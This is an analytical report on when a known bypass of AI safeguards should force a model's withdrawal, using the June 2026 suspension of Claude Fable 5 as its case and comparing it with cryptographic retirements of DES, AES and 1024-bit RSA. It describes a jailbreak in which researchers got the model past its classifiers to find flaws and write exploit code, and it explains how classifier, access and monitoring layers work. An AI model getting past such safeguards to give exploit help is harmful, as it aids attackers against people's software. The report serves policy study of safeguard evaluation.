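# When a known attack on AI safeguards should force withdrawal rather than patching

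## What it means to break a safeguard, to patch it and to withdraw it

Companies that release AI models add safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People find ways around these safeguards, called bypasses or jailbreaks. Suppose millions of people use a model every day, and a researcher shows that a technique gets past its safeguards. Some experts who see the demonstration think the technique will help real attackers, while others think it provides nothing that a free tool would not. The company can keep the model running while its engineers block the technique, or it can switch the model off, temporarily or permanently.

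The US government and the developer Anthropic disagreed about such a case in June 2026, when an export-control order led the company to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

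AI developers have little experience with decisions of this kind, but cryptography, the science of protecting information with mathematics, has about fifty years of it. Cryptographers have repeatedly had to decide what to do about known weaknesses in systems that banks, governments and websites depended on. There are records of when the warnings came, when the authorities acted and what happened in between. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces several of these decisions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government. The encryption standard DES appeared in 1977. A stopgap, Triple DES, followed in 1999 and a full replacement, AES, in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in another algorithm, SHA-1, in 2005, and NIST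 now recommends abandoning it completely by the end of 2030.

### Ciphers, keys and security strength

A cipher is a procedure for turning readable text into text that looks like noise, and back again. A secret key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones), controls the procedure. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) defines a key as something that lets only those who have it reproduce or reverse the operation. The procedure itself is usually public. Anyone can read the specification of the cipher AES, for example, so its users rely on keeping their keys secret.

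An attacker without the key can always guess. A 3-bit key has 2³ = 8 possible values, and each further bit doubles the number of keys to try. Cryptographers say a system has a security strength of *s* bits if breaking it takes about 2ˢ operations. A machine that tests a billion keys per second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. For 56 bits, the length of a DES key, it takes 2.3 years, and a thousand such machines take 20 hours. At 80 bits, the single machine takes 38 million years. At 128 bits, the shortest key that AES allows, it takes about 10²² years, which is several hundred billion times the age of the universe.

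A cipher's strength equals its key length only as long as guessing keys is the best attack. Triple DES in its stronger form uses three 56-bit keys, 168 bits in all, but Barker and Barker credit it with 112 because some attacks take less work than trying every key. When cryptographers call a cipher broken, they often mean only that somebody has found a shortcut of this sort, which misleads outsiders. A method that cut the work against a 128-bit cipher to 2¹²⁰ operations would make the attacker's job 256 times lighter, but the machine above would still need some 4 × 10¹⁹ years. A theoretical break is an attack like this, which beats a system's claimed strength but requires too many resources for anyone to carry out. A practical attack is one that a realistic adversary has the resources and a reason to carry out. Theoretical breaks can become practical attacks as computers get cheaper and mathematicians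 improve the shortcuts.

The measure is under revision. Barker and Barker write that progress in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for very different algorithms. Their draft therefore adds five categories, each defined by a reference task. For example, an algorithm belongs to the lowest category if breaking it takes at least as many resources as searching for a 128-bit key.

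### Hash functions, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes an input of any length and, without using a key, produces a short output of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint of the input. There are far more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. Two inputs that share an output are called a collision, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find one.

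Collisions take less work to find than one might expect, because the attacker can compare every output with every other instead of looking for a match to one particular output. (The same arithmetic makes a shared birthday more likely than not in a group of 23 people.) A hash function with an output of *n* bits can therefore offer at most about *n*/2 bits of strength against collisions. SHA-1, with its 160-bit output, should have offered 80 bits, but researchers discovered in 2005 that it offered fewer.

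Digital signatures are the main reason to worry about this. A signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. In practice the signer hashes the document and signs the hash. If an attacker can prepare a harmless contract and a fraudulent one with the same hash, a signature on the harmless contract is also valid for the fraudulent one. Barker and Barker therefore rate a signature by the weaker of its two parts, the hash function or the signature algorithm.

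A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or website. The signature comes from a certification authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust. Anyone who obtains an authority's private key can issue fraudulent certificates and use them to impersonate a bank or a software company. A practical collision attack can make the same fraud possible without anyone stealing a key.

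### The layers of an AI safeguard

No single measure prevents a model from being misused, so developers combine several. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes safeguards that block harmful behaviour within the system from those that keep dangerous people from accessing it. It also includes maintenance, which keeps both kinds effective as new bypasses appear.

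The innermost layer is the model's own training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers that pass flagged requests to a less capable model to answer, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Access limits determine who may use which version. Anthropic offered the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The last layer is monitoring, in which the company keeps records of use (30 days' worth for Fable 5) and searches them for attacks that the other layers missed. OpenAI layers its safeguards in much the same way.

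According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether an alarm leads in time to human review, restricted access or a rollback of the system.

A classifier can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and the developer chooses which mistake to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin makes a bypass harder to judge, because a person who gets past a classifier may obtain only help that the developer never considered dangerous.

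Other bypasses reach the behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop. A narrow bypass unblocks one such behaviour, while a universal bypass unblocks a whole class of them with one technique. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Somebody who attacks a company's network has to find a way in, take control of more machines and avoid notice. If a bypass helps with only one of these tasks, the attacker still needs the skill to do the others. Anthropic therefore rates narrow harmful bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity.

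The company has an interest in that view, since it regards every bypass reported for Fable 5 as minor. But the reasoning is sound within limits, and the draft scale that Anthropic later published for grading bypasses allows for an exception. A single output can be serious enough to require a response on its own, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in very widely used software.

Safeguards also vary a good deal between models. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with widely accessible bypasses related to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It found that some models resisted them while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

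### Patch and withdrawal

A patch is a change that blocks a known attack while the system stays in service. For an AI model, this often means a retrained classifier. Anthropic trained one before it brought Fable 5 back, and reported that it blocks the technique at issue in over 99% of cases. The company accepted more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging as a result. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and it is harder to measure how well the classifier would block variations devised later.

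Withdrawal means taking a system, or some uses of it, out of service. It can be partial, temporary or final. For example, when NIST disallows a cipher, federal agencies may not encrypt anything new with it but may still decrypt old files. A full withdrawal protects against attacks that nobody has discovered yet, which a patch does only by luck. It also takes the system away from all its honest users, including the security staff who use it for defence.

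The existence of a bypass is not enough reason to choose withdrawal over patching. Anthropic said in its June statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow bypass, and that it suspected no developer could yet build a model that resists all of them. If that is right, a rule that any bypass forces withdrawal would leave no model in service.

### Real, serious, repairable

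People who argue about a bypass are often answering different questions: whether the attack is real, whether it is serious, and whether the operator can repair the system in time. Software security has procedures that treat these questions separately. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, guidance from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes a process in which an analyst first validates a report and then ranks it against others. The vendor develops a remedy, ideally a patch, only after those two steps.

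An attack is confirmed by reproducing it. Anyone can confirm a hash collision in seconds by hashing the two files and comparing the results. To confirm a bypass, a tester has to repeat the technique, see how reliably it works, and check that the answer contains something the safeguards were supposed to stop. People can disagree about the last check. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

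The seriousness of a bypass depends on its capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A bypass can work every time and still give an attacker nothing of value, just as a theoretical break of a cipher can be real and, for now, harm nobody. Experts who agree on every detail of a demonstration can still disagree about the capability gain, because they have to estimate who would use the bypass, for what, and with what alternatives available. In mid-2026 the AI industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a bypass, and Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. In the rest of this report, a contested bypass is one that everyone accepts as real but whose seriousness is disputed among informed parties.

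The relevant measure for repair is exposure time, the period during which someone knows of an effective attack that has not yet been blocked. It begins when the first person finds the attack, which may be well before anyone reports it. A moderate bypass that circulates online with no fix in sight may do more damage than a severe one that is known only to a trustworthy researcher and can be fixed within a day. Anthropic's draft scale lets graders raise the severity of a bypass that has no near-term remedy. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a high grade can then mean either that the bypass is very harmful or that it is merely hard to fix, and those two findings may call for different responses.

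Answering one of the questions settles little about the others. A developer can patch a bypass quickly without conceding that it was serious, for example. Anthropic blocked the technique behind the June order while maintaining that it gave access only to routine defensive work. Some of the questions also take longer to answer than others. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique by the day the order arrived, but its review of the evidence with the government and other partners continued for about two more weeks, and the public had no access to the model throughout that time.

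## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The public had used Fable 5 for three days when the order arrived. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in. The company relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep those abilities from the general public. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, and Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal bypass. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a review in Understanding AI, described them as almost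 certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trust suffered again when Anthropic approved about 50 more organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. However, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government several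 times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. If the Post is right, the administration was already considering controls when it learned of the bypass, and it is hard to know how much the decision depended on the bypass itself.

### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 in the days after its launch. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him.

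The warning looks less accidental in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), which cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It is also unclear how many companies had found a workaround. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon phoned senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one workaround. The calls might reflect six separate discoveries or one that all six companies had heard about. Neither Axios nor Fox Business named the other five companies.

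What Amazon's researchers did is less disputed. They got Fable 5 to carry out vulnerability work that its safeguards should have blocked. The model identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic acknowledged this on 30 June, whereas its statement of 12 June had mentioned only the identification of known, minor vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the test material consisted of open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Neither she nor Anthropic describes the model finding a new flaw in software that people use, or attacking a live system.

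### The calls of 12 June

On Friday, 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down. Almost all accounts of these conversations come from unnamed people on the two sides, and they conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with the company for hours early that day without success. Senior White House officials gave Politico a similar account and called the export controls a last resort. But an Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. Sources close to the company say it had no earlier warning.

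The accounts can be partly reconciled. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., but Anthropic did not receive the letter imposing the controls until 5:21 p.m., which left time for the further calls that people on both sides describe. The accounts of the morning are harder to reconcile because they differ on whether officials raised the problem before 1 p.m. The two sides also disagree about how easy it was to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was unavailable, while a source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

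The most important accusation for judging the withdrawal is that Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he had refused, and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. Sacks also accused the company of putting its consumer model before safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

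Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since a company can decline to pull a model within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it. Security experts cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) thought fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research, with no guarantee against new bypasses. If they were right, Anthropic could not have patched the model by the deadline, so the choice between fixing and withdrawing it was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

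Anthropic's complaint about missing evidence also needs some qualification. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern. But by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it correctly believed was the basis of the order, so it knew which technique was at issue. It still had no official statement of what was wrong or what would count as a repair.

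### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls. It meant Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June listed exports, re-exports and transfers within the United States among the controlled activities.

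The order was so far-reaching because it covered transfers within the country. US export law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", equivalent to sending it abroad. The order therefore barred Anthropic from giving access to a French engineer in Chicago, just as it did to one in Paris, and to its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once and carried criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic could not keep serving Americans while it built such a check. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

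Officials may have wanted this result. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the administration used a rule about foreigners to bring about a general withdrawal. Some lawyers doubted that it had the power to do this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June reported that the withdrawal left developers' automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

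### How serious was the gap?

The government's case rested on the capability of the model behind the safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This is a coherent reason for treating similar bypasses differently, since a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose the strongest hacking tool available, and the same gap in a weaker model's safeguards would expose less. Anthropic had itself said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong protections.

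In response, Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to less capable models and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and for that task Anthropic lists those three models and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The company concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that Amazon had got no further than the safety margin.

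The comparison is good evidence that the exploit Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 would help an attacker little, if a small model such as Haiku 4.5 can write the same one. It is much weaker evidence about what else they could have obtained. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple, and easy tasks cannot separate a strong model from a weak one. To learn whether the technique gave access to the abilities that worried officials, someone would have to try it on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Neither Anthropic nor the government published such a test in June, so the officials' claim about "full" abilities has no public support and Anthropic's denial rests mainly on its own word. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the officials were defending an order they had already issued.

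Officials also gave reasons for the order that had little to do with Amazon's technique. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan noted that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised it with the company. These motives call for different remedies. A better classifier can block a known technique, but it does not strengthen government networks, and a suspected intruder is a reason to investigate accounts. If officials did not agree on what they wanted the company to achieve, Anthropic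 would have had trouble satisfying the government quickly.

### What outside experts thought

Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report in the days after the order. She founded the firm Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked for help that software defenders need every day, had done several of the steps by hand, and had not bypassed a safeguard. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully stop the model from giving such help, and that trying would make it worse at defence.

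Moussouris's argument establishes that the work was useful to defenders, but Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that an attacker could use the same process to search for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can help repair it. Moussouris judged that the benefit outweighs this risk, and other specialists could reasonably disagree. Anthropic had also chosen her as its reviewer, but the objection that reached the press was political. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", and suggested that her involvement had inflamed the dispute.

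About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly, and that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is good evidence about the tools that professionals already had, but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris's fellow signatories had not read the report, as Luta Security acknowledged. Although the signatories were on Anthropic's side, their argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's claim that no other model matches Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws.

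Other critics focused on the standard that the order implied. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times, in remarks carried by The Irish Times, that specialists widely agree that developers cannot fully fix bypasses. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Officials said GPT-5.5 was below the Mythos threshold, but that answers the objection only if the technique gave access to something above the threshold, which was in dispute.

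The independent specialists whom Fortune and Axios quoted by name criticized the order. Sacks and officials, most of them anonymous, defended it. The closest thing to outside support came from an unnamed technology policy expert in Washington, who told Fox Business that a company leading the debate on AI safety should expect a tough response if it seems reluctant to address a safety concern. That argument is about Anthropic's conduct, not whether the bypass was dangerous. The lack of named independent defenders is weak evidence about the technical question, because people with access to classified assessments could not have discussed them in public.

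### Talks, repair and return

By Sunday, 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later Politico reported the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge how dangerous a future bypass is.

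The discussions became more technical. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted at first to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. The government ran its own tests. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, decided that Anthropic's changes were not good enough, and the company made more.

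Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which was understandable because Anthropic knew who its users were, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. A day later the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable 5, although other agencies had. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July.

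Anthropic retrained the classifier to fix the problem. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique still gets past it in less than 1% of cases, and the model may then give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which fits the company's view of the risk, since Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

The result partly bears out Moussouris's prediction. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the fix caused more false alarms. The company gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders could not tell how much it hindered defenders. It was also unclear whether the fix made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, users got more false alarms and little added security, but if officials were right, the fix was probably worth the extra false alarms.

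In return for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it detected, and to help write standards for later models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, attributes these terms to Lutnick. Anthropic said that before it broadly releases a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work beside the government's testers. It will also notify officials of significant bypasses and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. The company promised computing power for government research and began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

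Most of these commitments concern the next model and would give officials a chance to object before its release, when a delay is much less disruptive than a recall. They do not specify what finding would justify withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic continued to ask for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

When Fable 5 returned, the public had still not seen Amazon's report or the results of the government's tests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios gave a different impression, saying that CAISI had found the company's changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards strong overall but wanted this gap closed, though only CAISI's own findings could confirm that. There was a reason to keep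 a working technique private, although press reports had described this one in outline by 15 June. But the government could have published how Fable 5 and weaker models scored on the same tasks, with the bypass in use, without explaining how the bypass worked.

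## When an attack is cheap enough to matter: DES, 1024-bit RSA and AES

The US government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. Cryptographers judge an attack on a cipher by its cost. They count the operations it needs, work out what machines could perform them and how fast, and compare the price with what a given attacker can spend. They also take into account any access the attack requires, such as to a device that will sign whatever the attacker submits. No single figure separates a theoretical break from a practical attack, because an intelligence agency can spend more than a thief, and a state secret is worth more than a card payment.

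### DES

Cryptographers knew that DES could be broken by trying all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ of them, but they disagreed about how much a fast enough machine would cost. In 1976, before DES became a standard, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) held a workshop that used the design of a key-recovery machine as its test problem. A year later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, published a design for a machine that would have cost $20 million and recovered one key per day, according to a summary by the Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton.

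Michael Wiener presented a far cheaper design in 1993. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) describes a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Its 57,600 chips would each test 50 million keys per second. Wiener relied on mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the estimate as a guess about future chips.

US officials still maintained that decrypting one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group usually called EFF, built a machine in 1998 for less than $250,000. It tested more than 88 billion keys per second and won a public codebreaking contest in 56 hours. At that speed, the whole search takes

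2⁵⁶ ÷ (88 × 10⁹) ≈ 819,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 days.

On average, the search finds the right key halfway through, after 4.7 days. EFF was somewhat lucky in the contest, since 56 hours is enough to test only a quarter of the keys. Rambus gives a slightly higher speed of 92 billion keys per second, which lowers the average to 4.5 days, as *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) reported.

If each machine runs for three years, the hardware costs about $18,000 per key for Diffie and Hellman's design, $130 for Wiener's and $1,100 for EFF's. These figures ignore electricity and inflation. EFF paid more per key than Wiener had projected, but it built only one machine and spent most of its budget on one-time research and design. Dr. Dobb's Journal called the predictions of falling costs, which went back to the late 1970s, "dead-on".

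Volunteers had already found a DES key in 39 days with tens of thousands of computers connected over the internet, and EFF discovered no new weakness. Diffie explained that the new machine still mattered because it could work unnoticed in a private room, while a collaboration as large as the volunteers' can't be hidden and so is useless against real secrets. In the foreword to EFF's book about the project (EFF, 1998), he wrote that the question was how cheaply someone could extract DES keys, and for what purposes. In 1977 extracting a key took a government or a very large company with a valuable target, but by 1998 a small nonprofit could do it.

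NIST withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after EFF's demonstration and 28 years after adopting it. The early critics were right about the key length, but a bank that used DES in 1980 was probably not making a mistake, since few of its adversaries had $20 million to spend on reading its messages. Wiener's design made the case for staying with DES much weaker, but in late 1997 DES was still in 747 encryption products, between a third and half of the market.

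### AES

With AES, by contrast, cryptographers found a break and rightly kept the cipher. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the first attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key. Their biclique attack groups keys so that the attacker can reuse parts of the calculation. For AES with a 128-bit key, it cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2¹²⁶·¹, a factor of just under four.

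A billion machines, each a billion times as fast as EFF's, would need about 33 years to carry out the attack. The attacker would also have to choose 2⁸⁸ blocks of text, about 5 × 10²⁷ bytes, and get the victim to encrypt them. The attack was too expensive for any adversary by the measure that ruled out DES, and would have been even at a millionth of the cost.

A first attack often leads to stronger ones, but that depends on whether the technique has room to improve. The biclique attack works through all the keys and only saves effort on each, so refining it can never give the enormous saving that a practical attack would need. A different method might, but the 2011 result was no evidence that one existed. Replacing AES would have been expensive and would have moved its users to a cipher that experts had studied less.

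AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Researchers also measure its remaining security margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos produced an improved attack of this kind, along with an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considered the two results very different in quality. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic emphasised that neither affected software in use. Fifteen years after the biclique attack, there is still no known practical attack on the full cipher.

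### Retiring 1024-bit RSA by forecast

RSA, a public-key system for encryption and signatures, is harder to assess because attackers can factor a public number instead of guessing keys one by one. The key's owner multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *N* with another number, *e*. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that anyone who can factor *N* can compute φ(*N*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and from that the private number *d*, for which *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by φ(*N*). With *d*, the attacker can decrypt messages and sign in the owner's name.

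The best factoring methods are so much faster than trial and error that a 1024-bit RSA key has far less than 1024 bits of strength. NIST rates it at about 80 bits, a 2048-bit key at 112 and a 3072-bit key at 128. These ratings make it possible to forecast when a key length will become unsafe. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, an attacker with a fixed budget can do twice as much work after each halving, which is equivalent to taking one bit off every key. In 1998, $250,000 was enough to attack 56 bits. At that rate, the same sum would be enough for 80 bits after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, in 2034. An attacker with a thousand times as much money could attack about ten more bits, and so would reach 80 bits 15 years earlier, in 2019. The estimate is crude, because it treats factoring like a search for a DES key and assumes steady progress, but it gives a date to plan around before anyone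 has succeeded.

In its 2005 key-management guidance, NIST accepted 80-bit strength only until the end of 2010. It later gave signers more time, then disallowed new 1024-bit RSA signatures after 2013. The public factoring records were consistent with this schedule. Factoring a 512-bit RSA number had taken 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer, according to Clayton. In 2007 Aoki, Franke and colleagues factored 2¹⁰³⁹ − 1. Its special form made this orders of magnitude easier than breaking a 1024-bit RSA key, but they thought their methods gave new insight into whether the harder job was feasible. In December 2009 another team factored a 768-bit RSA number and estimated that 1024 bits would be about a thousand times harder. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 15 years to fall by a factor of a thousand, though a government could have shortened the wait by spending more.

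Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key, though the records moved quickly in 2026. In September, an engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, as Scientific American reported. The 896-bit RSA-896 was factored 16 days later, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. For that record, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

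NIST therefore acted at least 13 years before a public demonstration. That was a sensible precaution because most users could move to a 2048-bit key in the same system. They did not have to trust a new algorithm, and the main drawback was slower signing.

### Google DeepMind's findings of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results that lower the cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA, and published them in the papers *Faster Affine Root* and *Fan Factories*. Its AI agents did the work under human guidance. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) names Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta as the project's leaders. They worked with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

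*Faster Affine Root* describes a way to forge signatures without finding the private key. The attacker submits chosen data to a signing device about 4 billion times, and can later use the answers to compute a signature on something the device never signed. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery took 391 core-years (years of computing on a single processor core). In September, another group had needed 1,380 core-years for the same key. Factoring that key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years. If an hour on one core costs two cents, a forgery costs about $70,000 and factoring the key costs $88 million to $175 million.

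The forgery is harder than the price of computing suggests, because the attacker also needs access to the signing device. At 1,000 signatures per second, the device would take 46 days to answer 4 billion requests, and its owner might notice. The September group's experiment used a real hardware security module, a device that guards keys, and took five months. DeepMind's agents used a software imitation of one and finished the calculation in 3.2 days. Most of their saving came from better code and organisation, not from a new way of breaking RSA.

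For designers of such devices, the more important finding concerns padding, the fixed data that many standards add to a message before signing it. Experts knew that padding made forgery harder but not by how much. DeepMind found that this protection disappears once the attacker controls about half of the signed block (65 of 128 bytes in one common format). Forgery is harder if the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash. DeepMind estimates that its new method for this case is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but nobody has run it on keys of realistic size. The attack does not apply if the device computes the hash itself, so some owners could protect their systems without replacing the key.

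*Fan Factories* deals with factoring many keys together, which lets attackers do some of the work once and reuse it for every key of the same length. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) finds that the work per key grows roughly as *L*¹·⁷⁰⁴ for a large batch, compared with *L*¹·⁹⁷⁶ for a single key, where *L* is a quantity that rises with key length. These formulas describe growth and do not give a reliable estimate of the work needed for 1024 bits. DeepMind puts the work for each additional 1024-bit key about 30 times lower, but Antipov compares this with factoring keys one at a time, and WATTBA with earlier batch methods. On Antipov's reading, each further key would still take at least 17,000 core-years, after preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. The saving comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the algorithm.

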